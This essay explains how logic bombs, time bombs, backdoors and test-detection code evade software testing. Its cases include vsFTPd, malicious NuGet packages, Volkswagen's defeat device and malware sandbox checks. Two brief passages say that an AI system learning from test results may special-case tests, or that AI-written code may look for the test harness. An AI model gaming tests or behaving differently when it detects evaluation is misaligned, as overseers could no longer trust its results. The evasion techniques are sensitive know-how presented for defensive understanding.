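# Logic bombs, time bombs and environment detection: what running a program can and cannot reveal

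## How a program can pass every test and still misbehave

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A program can behave correctly in every observed run and still contain instructions that do something else under a condition none of those runs met. The condition may be a particular input, a date, a count of earlier uses, or some feature of the machine. Harmful code that someone has hidden behind such a condition is called a logic bomb. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a logic bomb as code "intentionally inserted into a software system" that sets off a malicious function when specified conditions are met.

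A logic bomb consists of a trigger, which is the condition that changes the program's behaviour, and a payload, which is what the program does once that condition holds. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies this division to the small industrial computers that control water treatment, power and chemical plants. A payload there may move a valve or pump, forge a sensor reading or lock the operators out. The bomb passes the tests that engineers run before a plant goes live because the attacker designed its trigger to stay inactive in normal operation.

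### Inputs, surroundings and the verdict on a run

We can treat a program as a function p(x, e). The declared input x is what the caller supplies, such as an amount, a file to convert or a search term. The environment e is everything else the program can read, such as the clock, files on the disk, replies from the network, the make of the machine, and any state left by earlier runs. Barr, Harman and colleagues make the same distinction in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Their set of stimuli contains everything that can change a program's observable behaviour. The tester's explicit inputs are only a subset, and the rest includes configuration settings, database contents and device states.

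A test runs the program with one input x in one environment e and checks the result. A suite of a thousand tests therefore samples a thousand pairs (x, e). Testers choose x with some care but tend to accept whatever e the test machine supplies at the time, so the thousand pairs may contain hardly more than one environment.

The tester then needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding whether the result was right. It may be a list of expected answers, a formula, an older version of the program or a person reading the screen. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from what the tester did and saw to true or false, where "partial" means that it gives no verdict for some runs. They compare it with an imaginary oracle that is always right. A real oracle is sound if every run it accepts was correct, and complete if it accepts every correct run. In general, no oracle can be both.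 An unsound oracle lets a wrong run pass, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, and an incomplete one produces false alarms.

Tests also miss misbehavior because an oracle examines only part of what a program does. Course slides from the University of Waterloo describe a program that displays a list of filenames and then deletes the files. A check that only compares the displayed list with the expected one would pass this program. The slides advise programmers to read "and nothing else" into the specification of any security-relevant program, and then ask how to test for that.

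An execution-based check judges a program by running it and observing the result. Such a check can miss misbehaviour if its oracle, the means of deciding whether a result is correct, is poor. Even with a perfect oracle, it can miss misbehaviour if nobody ran the program with the combination of input and environment that triggers it.

### A fee calculator with one wrong answer

Suppose a payment company charges 2 per cent of each transfer, rounded down to a whole cent, with a minimum of 50 cents and a maximum of 50 dollars. Its fee calculator receives the amount in cents and a 32-bit reference number, which is a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Under the specification, the reference number must not affect the fee.

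```
def fee_for(amount, reference):
    fee = amount * 2 // 100
    if fee < 50:
        fee = 50
    if fee > 5000:
        fee = 5000
    if reference == 2718281828:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The comparison with 2718281828 is the trigger, and setting the fee to zero is the payload. For every other reference number the function is right whatever the amount. A tester who has not seen the code writes ten cases:

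| Amount (cents) | Reference | Expected fee | Returned fee |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,499 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,550 | 1000 | 51 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 123456789 | 200 | 200 |
| 99,999 | 2147483647 | 1,999 | 1,999 |
| 249,999 | 2147483648 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| 250,000 | 3000000000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 250,050 | 4294967294 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4294967295 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

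All ten tests pass, and the suite is reasonably careful. It checks values on both sides of the points where the minimum and the maximum take effect. It also includes the smallest and largest reference numbers, and the two in the middle of the range where programs that confuse signed with unsigned numbers go wrong.

Deleting the two lines that contain the trigger and the payload leaves a program without the bomb, which produces exactly the same table. A test can distinguish two programs only where their behavior differs, and these two differ at a single reference number. The suite used ten reference numbers, and a program with a bomb on any of the other 4,294,967,286 would also have passed every test.

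Let s be the specification, τ the trigger and b the payload. Then p(x, e) = s(x, e) when τ(x, e) is false, and p(x, e) = b(x, e) when it is true. If τ is false for every pair in the suite, every run is correct, so even a perfect oracle accepts them all.

The trigger in the calculator is in x. If the program instead compared today's date with a date next spring, the trigger would be in e, and a tester could try all four billion reference numbers this afternoon without seeing a wrong fee. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues) describes such a program, a navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a fixed date and afterwards requests a long one. Running it before that date reveals nothing wrong. A tool that forced the program into the later branch would still get a route, and would need a detailed account of what the app should do before it could classify that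 route as harmful.

### Terms for hidden conditions and for the checks on them

Trigger-conditioned code meets its specification except when a particular condition, the trigger, holds. The term applies whether or not anyone intended the misbehaviour. A logic bomb is the narrower case in which someone deliberately hid harmful code that runs when the trigger holds, and a time bomb is a logic bomb triggered by a date or an amount of elapsed time. MITRE's *CWE-511*, the entry for both in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, lists clocks, random number generators and counters as typical triggers.

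A backdoor is hidden access that a secret input opens to anyone who knows it. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a cash machine that should permit a transaction when the number the customer keys in matches the number on the card. If a programmer adds the condition "or the customer keyed in 9999", that PIN works with every card. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon) divides a backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state that the payload leads to. The fee calculator comes close to this pattern if its author means to use the number for free transfers.

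Environment detection is a program's use of clues about where it is running to tell a test from real use. For example, a calculator might charge the proper fee only while testing software is present on the machine. Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs, or the software that runs the tests, and returns the expected answer only then. For example, a function could store the ten fees in the table above and return zero for everything else. It would be wrong for almost every input, whereas the calculator is wrong at one reference number, but both pass every test. The incentive to special-case is strongest when passing the tests is the whole aim, as it can be for a student with a marked exercise or an AI system that learns from test results.

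Coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that a set of tests executes. The ten cases execute seven of the calculator's eight statements and never reach the one that sets the fee to zero. For this reason, MITRE recommends measuring coverage in live testing and then closely inspecting whatever the tests did not execute. Fuzzing is automated testing with very many generated inputs. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes a coverage-guided form, in which the fuzzer saves promising inputs and alters them to make new ones. Residual risk is the probability that the next test, drawn from the same source as the earlier ones, reveals a previously unseen bug.

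Differential testing means running two programs, two versions of a program, or one program in two environments on the same input and comparing what they do, so that each run serves as an oracle for the other. Symbolic execution replaces concrete values with unknowns and solves for the inputs that lead down each path. In the calculator, the path to the payload yields the equation "reference = 2718281828". Some tools examine code and flag suspicious conditions. Their false positive rate, the share of clean programs they wrongly flag, matters because, as Fratantonio and colleagues point out, not every trigger is part of a logic bomb.

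### Accidents, announced conditions and concealed ones

Suppose a customer with reference number 2718281828 reports having paid no fee. The programmer may have made a mistake, perhaps a damaged table entry, so that nobody chose the number or knew about it. Alternatively, the number may belong to the company's own settlement account, and the manual may exempt it. In that case the program is behaving properly and the tester was working from an incomplete specification. Trial software that stops after thirty days also contains a disclosed condition, and so does a feature flag, a documented setting that switches a function on for some users. (People also use "time bomb" for the mechanism in a test release that openly expires on a fixed date.) A third possibility is that somebody secretly added the number for private gain.

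The observed run is identical in all these histories. Disclosing the condition changes the specification s but not p, so running p cannot show whether anyone disclosed it. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, therefore looks beyond the mechanism and proposes that it counts as a backdoor only if it meets tests of intent, consent and access.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the code is available. A programmer may add a feature for remote debugging that also lets intruders in, which Landwehr and colleagues class as intentional but not malicious. Thomas and Francillon treat an explicit comparison with a secret value as clear evidence of intent. By that standard, the line in the fee calculator would be deliberate, although it might still be a test account that a developer forgot to remove. They also find that a deliberate backdoor is technically indistinguishable from an accident if its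 payload is reached through what looks like an ordinary programming error. In that case, only outside evidence, such as the record of who changed the code and when, can point to intent.

### Why intent matters to a tester

Even if accidental and deliberate flaws look the same when a program runs, intent matters to testers because it affects where the wrong answers lie in relation to the tests. Landwehr and colleagues argued that more testing and code review may work reasonably well if most security flaws are accidents, but are much less likely to help if the significant ones are malicious.

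Accidental faults follow patterns that a tester can exploit. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that most software failures depend on one or two parameters, and progressively fewer on three or more. For example, a two-parameter fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Kacker and Kuhn's *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* adds that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six interacting variables. NIST therefore describes testing all combinations of up to six factors as "effectively exhaustive".

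The fault in the fee calculator depends on only one variable, but it is still hard to find by testing combinations, because a tester can try only a manageable number of values for each variable and this fault needs one exact value out of four billion. The pattern describes how many variables accidental faults tend to involve, and a person writing a fault on purpose can make its condition as narrow as they like.

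Accidental flaws can also escape testing, and Landwehr and colleagues note that those that do may well sit in rarely used parts of a program. But the programmer who made the mistake wasn't trying to avoid the tests, so each new and different test has some chance of finding it. Someone who plants a trigger can read the test plan, or guess the testers' habits (round numbers, boundary values, today's date), and choose a condition the tests won't meet. A thousand more tests in the same style may then add nothing. Random inputs remove part of this advantage because nobody can predict them, but the trigger can still be made so narrow that a random input is unlikely to set it off.

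Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare designing cryptographic protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", because an opponent can alter messages on the network. The more common problem is Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes as one with random errors and mistakes. With a logic bomb, the opponent has written part of the program itself.

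We can generalize from tested pairs (x, e) to untested ones only if the two groups are alike in the respects that matter. That is often a fair assumption for accidental faults, because nobody arranged for them to occur only in untested pairs. Someone who hides a trigger is trying to arrange exactly that, which leaves open what we can still conclude about the untested pairs from a clean run.

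## Triggers in practice: inputs, dates and accumulated state

How much a tester can infer from a clean run depends on what the trigger checks and how often tests happen to satisfy it. Some triggers in real software check the caller's input, while others check the clock or a slowly changing condition in the program's environment, such as whether an employee's account is still enabled or how long a train has stood still.

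### Secret inputs

In 2011 attackers replaced the official download of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server for Unix machines, with an altered copy. Anyone who entered ":)" as the username on a server running that copy could open a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes this case and that of ProFTPD, another file-transfer server, whose download site attackers had broken into in 2010. A particular word after the HELP command triggered the ProFTPD backdoor. Users could download the backdoored releases for several days.

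Printable ASCII characters give only 9,025 two-character names, so someone trying them at random would need about nine thousand attempts on average to hit the smiley. But hardly anyone uses a smiley as an account name, and ordinary login tests cover a valid account, a wrong password, an unknown user and perhaps a name that is too long. A tester who did type the smiley would also have had to notice the new shell, and a test that checks only the server's replies to the login does not look for one. Tests that the projects' developers ran on the source repository could not have helped, because the attackers had tampered with the release packages outside it.

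In the 2021 PHP incident, the malicious code did enter the repository. Intruders breached the Git server that holds the source of PHP, a language behind many websites, and added a backdoor that let a visitor run code on the web server by sending a specially made HTTP header, a line of information sent with a request. Ordinary browsers do not send this header, and regression tests, which repeat checks that earlier versions passed, would not normally send it either. Developers caught the change before it reached an official release. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, a combination of manual inspection and chance uncovered these incidents and the 2024 backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils. They add that the automated checks that projects now run on each change cannot detect such commits.

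A case from September 2026 has a much narrower trigger. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes mathmain, a package on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The package is a copy of the popular mathematics library mathjs with a few additions. One is in the function that solves systems of linear equations, which splits the matrix of coefficients into a lower triangular matrix L and an upper triangular matrix U. The altered function calculates the answer, passes L to an extra routine, and returns the answer unchanged.

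The extra routine writes L out as text and uses this text as a password to derive a 256-bit key. With the key, it tries to decrypt first a file name and then the file itself. If the key is right, the program runs the decrypted file, a remote-access tool that lets an operator send further code to the machine. Any other L yields a wrong key, and the payload stays encrypted. Because the password depends only on L, more than one matrix can trigger the payload. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (2, 5) have the same L, with 0.5 below the diagonal. Still, an engineer solving real equations has practically no chance of producing the right L by accident.

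A test that compares the solver's answer with a known solution passes whether or not the payload runs, because the answer is correct either way. Reading the code reveals more, though less than in the fee calculator, where the secret number and its effect are both in plain text. A reader of mathmain can see that it calls a decryption routine, which an equation solver has no reason to do. SafeDep found the loader this way. But the reader cannot see which matrix triggers the loader or what the encrypted file does. SafeDep's first attempts to find the password failed, and the company had to break the encryption before it could describe the payload.

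This account comes from SafeDep, which found the malicious code and sells tools that block malicious packages. SafeDep published hashes of the original files, so others can check that they are examining the same code. It also reports finding the same loader in two more packages, and says the loader was not in the source on GitHub. As with vsFTPd, anyone who tested or reviewed the public repository would have missed it.

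### Dates and delays

The Jerusalem virus, which researchers found in 1987, infected programs on DOS machines. On every Friday the 13th from 1988 onwards, it deleted each program the user tried to run. Friday the 13th occurs once every 212 days on average, so a test suite run on one random day has about a 1 in 212 chance of meeting the date condition, however many inputs it contains.

A date trigger escapes testing if it is false for as long as the testing lasts, usually a few days or weeks, even if it is true for most of the year. The Blaster worm, which spread among Windows machines in August 2003, carried code to flood a Microsoft update site with traffic whenever the day of the month was later than the 15th or the month was later than August. That condition is true on 245 days of an ordinary year, but it was false on 11 August, when the worm appeared, and for the next four days.

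People could notice the Jerusalem virus and the Blaster worm before their trigger dates, because Jerusalem infected the same files repeatedly until they had visibly grown, and Blaster made machines restart as it spread. A time bomb planted by an employee doesn't spread, so it gives no such warning. Yung-Hsun Lin, a Unix administrator at the American company Medco Health Solutions, set one to go off on his birthday in 2004, but it failed because of a programming error. He corrected the error and reset the bomb for his next birthday, but another administrator found it some months earlier. Someone who writes a time bomb evidently has some of the tester's difficulty, since he cannot easily run the payload under real conditions to see whether it works.

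The longest delays among these cases are in a group of packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, reports that someone using the name shanhai666 published twelve packages there in 2023 and 2024. Three were harmless and nine contained sabotage code, about twenty lines among thousands that worked as described. Users had downloaded these nine packages 9,488 times. Most of them connect programs to databases and check the date at every query. The trigger date is 8 August 2027 in one SQL Server package, and 29 November 2028 in a second SQL Server package and in the packages for PostgreSQL and SQLite.

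After the date, each query has roughly a one in five chance of killing the whole application, with no warning and no entry in the error log. Pandya gives the probability as 20 per cent, but in the published code it is 19.2 per cent. The code draws a whole number from 1 to 99 (the C# function excludes its upper limit, 100) and kills the process if the number exceeds 80.

Socket, the security company where Pandya works, reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025, and SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* (2025) confirms their removal. Removing packages from a registry does not remove the copies that developers have already built into their applications. As of December 2026, both dates are still in the future, and an application containing one of these packages would pass every database test its owner ran today.

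If a tester sets the clock forward to 2030, twenty queries would have about a 98.6 per cent chance of crashing an application that contains any of the database packages. The same test would miss part of the ninth package, Sharp7Extend, because that part can kill the process from the day of installation but stops doing so on 6 June 2028. Sharp7Extend is disguised as an extension of a genuine library for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers.

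Sharp7Extend also contains a trigger that depends on the time since the process started, so testing with different calendar dates would not reveal it. Each time the process starts, the code picks a random period between 30 and 90 minutes, during which commands to the controller work normally. After that, about four in five commands fail while appearing to succeed, so a valve may not move or a safety system may not engage. A test suite that runs the program for five minutes and then shuts it down resets the timer each time, and could run every night for years without meeting the condition.

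### Why chance makes a date harder to recognise

If the database packages killed the application at every query after the trigger date, the failure would be repeatable. An engineer could restart the application, send the same query, watch it crash again, and trace the cause. Someone would soon try an older backup or a machine with a different date and notice the pattern.

If each query has a one in five chance of triggering a crash, the query that crashed the application will probably work when the engineer tries it again. The next crash comes on a different query, because the trigger is random and doesn't depend on the query's content. The failures have no input in common, and the log shows no error. Memory shortages, lost network connections and faulty hardware cause much the same failures, and an engineer would try those explanations first.

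Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If the draws are independent, the probability that an application survives n queries after the trigger date is (80/99)ⁿ, which is 81 per cent for one query, 53 per cent for three and 12 per cent for ten. An engineer who replaces a network cable and then tries three queries will see all three succeed more often than not, and may well conclude that the cable was at fault. An automated test that sends one query each night would fail about one night in five. Programmers call such tests "flaky" and often rerun them until they pass.

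Pandya's own figures show the limits of this disguise. An online shop making a hundred queries a minute would crash after about three seconds on average, and a bank making five hundred a minute would crash in under a second. Staff would be unlikely to mistake that for an occasional hardware fault, especially if it began on the same day at several companies. The crashes would look more like ordinary faults in a program that makes few queries. A back-office program that consults its database ten times a day would crash about twice a day, and its users might put up with that for months.

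A short test could have set off one of Sharp7Extend's triggers. A test suite that called the package's added connection method ten times on the day of installation would have had an 88 per cent chance of crashing. Pandya nevertheless writes that developers testing the package find it works as expected. That would be true of tests that used only the genuine library, which the package includes unmodified. In other tests, a developer may see the crash and blame the connection to the controller.

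### Accounts, idle time and location

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, which Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025) identifies as Eaton. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025), he began sabotaging its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in. He had also written what prosecutors called a kill switch. It checked whether his account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's central list of users, and locked everybody out if it was not. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

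The condition became true on 9 September 2019, and the lockout affected thousands of users around the world. The Justice Department states that the company had placed Lu on leave that day and asked for his laptop, but its prosecutors in Ohio wrote in a release that the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials. In March 2025 a jury convicted him of causing intentional damage to protected computers, and in August he was sentenced to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The department puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

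Any test that reached Lu's check while he still worked there would have found his account enabled. Running more tests wouldn't have helped, because they would all have read the same directory entry. Testers sometimes confirm that a disabled account can't log in, but they use an invented user. To see the payload run in advance, they would have needed a copy of the directory with Lu's own account disabled. A colleague reading the code, however, would have learned nearly everything from the name Lu chose for the check.

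The Polish train case, which the parties still dispute, involves several conditions at once. In 2022 Lower Silesian Railways had Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag, that needed maintenance. Railway Technology reports that the railway sent them to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of to Newag. Trains at the workshop would not start. According to RAILTARGET, when SPS coupled a working train to one of the stranded ones to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in very similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", which the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention. SPS, which faced a penalty for every day of delay, hired a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector to find the cause.

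Dragon Sector reverse-engineered the software in the trains' controllers, working out its logic from the machine code. The group reported that the software would lock a train and display false error codes after a certain date, or once the train had stood idle for a set time. One version contained GPS coordinates that limited the lock to independent workshops. An undocumented key combination in the driver's cab released the lock, but later versions removed the combination and kept the lock. In a later talk, *We've not been trained for this*, the group said operators had described paying Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, which took ten minutes.

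On that account, the software read exactly the variables that differ between ordinary use and workshop use. Trains routinely stand still for long periods during an overhaul but seldom do in daily service. A new train would have run properly in acceptance trials, held before the trigger date and away from the listed workshops. The coordinates make this case similar to environment detection, of which Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-known example, though the location to detect here was a competitor's workshop rather than a test laboratory.

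Newag denies the allegations and has called them part of a campaign by its competitors. In its own chronology of the dispute, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company accuses the hackers of endangering passengers and rejects responsibility for anomalies resulting from unauthorised interference with the control systems. But the first trains stopped before SPS had hired Dragon Sector, and Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that Newag admitted the group did not modify the trains' software.

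*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, and according to Woźniak the company demands almost six million złoty, about 1.4 million euros. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the court has ruled. A working group in the Polish parliament held three sessions on the dispute, and Gizmodo reported an investigation by the national competition office.

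### How the triggers came to light

None of the eleven cases in the table below was discovered by testing the software. The trains come closest, because the SPS workshop was in effect testing them when it tried to start them after servicing. This showed SPS that something was wrong, but finding the condition took reverse engineering. Published cases are a poor guide to how often tests succeed, however, because a logic bomb that a company's own test suite exposes before release will seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

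| Family | Variable read | Example | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Username | vsFTPd, 2011 | Manual inspection and chance |
| Input | Word after a command | ProFTPD, 2010 | Manual inspection and chance |
| Input | HTTP header | PHP, 2021 | Developers noticed the change before release |
| Input | Lower triangular factor of a matrix | mathmain, 2026 | SafeDep analysed the published package |
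| Date | Day of the week and month | Jerusalem virus, 1987 | Infected files grew |
| Date | Day and month | Blaster worm, 2003 | Infected machines restarted as it spread |
| Date | The author's birthday | Medco, set for 2004 and then 2005 | Another administrator found it |
| Date with chance | Clock and a random number | NuGet database packages, set for 2027 and 2028 | Socket examined the published packages |
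| Elapsed time with chance | Minutes since the process started, and a random number | Sharp7Extend | Socket examined the published package |
| State | Whether one user's account is enabled | Davis Lu, 2019 | The payload ran |
| State, date and place | Idle time, clock and GPS position | Newag Impuls trains, 2022 (disputed) | Trains stopped, and Dragon Sector reverse-engineered the software |

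## Code that recognises when it is being tested

Davis Lu's kill switch depended on the state of his account. A programmer can also write a payload that runs only when nobody appears to be testing the program. The program then has to read some part of its environment e and classify the current run as either a test or ordinary use.

Code can sometimes recognise a test from a single clue. From 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engine software checked whether the air conditioning was on. Official emissions tests at the time took place with it off, so a car with it running could not be in a test. When it was on, the software used a richer fuel mixture, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit. Contag, Li and colleagues report in *How They Did It* (2017) that General Motors paid an 11 million dollar fine and had to recall the cars.

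The air-conditioning switch was a poor test detector because it classed every car driven with the air conditioning off as being under test. That error did General Motors little harm, since those cars merely ran clean. The opposite error, mistaking a test for ordinary driving, would have exposed the software, but it could not happen while the official procedure kept the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues point out that such a detector need not be perfect if all its errors are harmless.

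### Why one difference is enough

Let α be the probability that the payload runs during a test, and γ the probability that it runs in ordinary use. The code's author wants α to be almost zero and γ to be high enough to be worth the trouble. A payload triggered by a clue that never appears in tests but appears in 30 per cent of ordinary runs has α = 0 and γ = 0.3.

The tester wants the gap γ − α to be zero for every possible detector. The largest achievable gap equals the total variation distance between two probability distributions, one over everything the program can read in tests and the other over everything it can read in use. This distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so combinations of readings must match too, even if each reading looks normal alone. Suppose a test machine differs from a real one in fifty independent ways, and the tester has a 95 per cent chance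 of removing each difference. The chance of removing all fifty is under 8 per cent, and the program's author needs only one remaining difference to detect the test.

Better engineering narrows this gap but rarely closes it, because most of the differences between testing and real use serve a purpose. Tests have to end, so they are shorter than real use. Laboratories run thousands of them, so they use small or shared machines. Regulators want results that are comparable and fair, so they fix and publish the test conditions. Measuring a program usually slows it down or adds something to the machine, and AI-written code that looks for the test harness is looking for such an addition.

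A tester can expose the payload with a single test that the detection code misclassifies as ordinary use, even if it detects all the others. This advantage helps only a tester who sometimes does something the code's author did not expect.

### How Volkswagen's software inferred a laboratory test

In an official emissions test, the car's driven wheels turn on a set of rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published speed profile. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. Anyone with the profile can calculate how far the car will have travelled by each second of the test.

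Bosch made the computer that controlled the engine in Volkswagen's diesel cars. This engine control unit read sensors and adjusted the fuel injection and exhaust treatment. Contag and colleagues reconstructed its logic from the machine code and from Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. The software set one variable to 1 when it detected a test and to 0 for normal driving. The documents call this variable the "customer-specific acoustic condition", and a reviewer would have learned much less from that name than from Lu's "IsDLEnabledinAD".

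When the engine started, the software checked the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure. It began in test mode if these were within permitted ranges, which were so wide (−50 to 140 degrees Celsius for each temperature) that nearly every journey began that way. The software then checked for signs that the car was not being tested. Early versions used the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator past a set point, and the number of engine revolutions.

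From about May 2007, the software also compared distance with time. It held several pairs of curves, each giving a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ for the distance a car would have covered at each moment of a particular test. If d(s) is the distance covered after s seconds, a journey matched pair i at time t if Lᵢ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ Uᵢ(s) at every moment up to t. Once no pair matched, the software switched to normal driving. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers the FTP-75 distance in under nine minutes, whereas the test takes 31, so a motorway journey would soon fail to match.

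The number of pairs of curves rose from five to seven and later to ten. Some of the later curves were loose, and one fitted ten official test cycles, which made it more likely that an ordinary journey would fit too. In versions from December 2014, three of the pairs therefore had an extra condition, which ruled out a test if the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, because a driver on rollers has no reason to steer. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

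The software's decision about whether the car was being tested changed how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust lowers nitrogen oxides (NOx) but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen avoided the conflict between low NOx and filter life by keeping NOx low only during tests.

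### What the cars emitted on the road

Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy when they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on public roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars on up to five routes in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work. Two of the cars also went through FTP-75 on a dynamometer. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with the highest emissions, A and B below, as Volkswagens. The legal limit for NOx was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

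| Average NOx (g/km) | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens passed comfortably in the laboratory. On the hill route, vehicle A emitted 35 times the limit and 68 times its laboratory result.

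The road tests could not show why emissions were so high. Vehicle C, which was not a Volkswagen, also emitted about ten times the limit on the hills, so a high reading on a demanding route does not by itself show that a car has a defeat device, the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Thompson and colleagues had found no fault codes in any of the cars. They suggested ordinary engineering explanations for vehicle B, including an undersized catalyst and a strategy of using less exhaust-treatment fluid. They also drove vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. On flat stretches with cruise control on, its emissions fell below the limit, so a road test confined to such stretches would have found nothing wrong.

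The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its notice of violation in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the software turned on full emission controls only during tests, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard in normal operation.

### Searching firmware for the curves

Contag and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in other versions of the software without running it. Their program, CurveDiff, searches a firmware image (the complete software of one control unit) for code that reads two curves at the same point in time and checks whether a third value lies between them. CurveDiff extracts those curves, converts the speeds in published test cycles into distances, and compares the two. It ignores the last tenth of each cycle because some versions switched mode shortly before the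 end, when the change would hardly affect the measured result.

The researchers gave it 963 images, and it successfully analysed 924. It flagged 406 of them, or 44 per cent, as containing a Volkswagen-type defeat device. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the checking code was present, but the manufacturer had filled in values that no journey could match. Analysing an image typically took less than two minutes.

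The 44 per cent figure applies to this collection of files, which came from tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. The share among cars on the road may differ. The study gives no false positive rate, but the curves are strong evidence of test detection because a speed profile from an American or European test has little other use inside an engine controller. In 247 images, the researchers also confirmed that the result of the check for a test affected the exhaust recirculation settings.

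CurveDiff finds only detectors that use such curves. When the researchers examined the software of a Fiat 500X by hand, they instead found a timer that made the car clean its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test. One part of the logic was labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and a parallel part "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. According to the researchers, the timer could work without one because the test would be over before the timer ran out.

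### How common environment checks are in malware

Security companies run suspicious programs in sandboxes, isolated machines that record what a program does. Some of the clues malware uses to recognise a sandbox concern hardware, because a sandbox often has fewer resources than a real computer or imitates one in software. Others concern timing, since monitoring slows a program down and analysts can watch each sample for only a few minutes. Malware also looks for signs of a human user, checks what it can reach over the network, and searches for the analyst's tools.

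Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) made the largest measurement of these checks in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*. They ran 183,340 Windows programs under a profiler that detected 53 known techniques and returned false answers to many of them so that the programs would keep running. About 158,000 of the programs started, and the table gives the share of these that used at least one technique.

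| Programs | Number that started | Used an environment check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware first seen in 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware first seen in 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware first seen in 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware first seen in 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware first seen in 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| 697 malware families, winter 2020–21 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Malware from targeted attacks | 3,601 | 29.6% |
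| Clean programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

In every group, the median program with any such check used one technique, which fits the argument that one difference is enough. The order of events suggests that many of these checks controlled the payload. In nearly three-quarters of the malware, most actions with visible effects, such as writing files or opening connections, came after the last check.

These rates probably understate the problem. The profiler detected only documented techniques and ran each program for only five minutes. The yearly samples also left out malware that most antivirus products had missed, because they included only files that at least ten products had already flagged.

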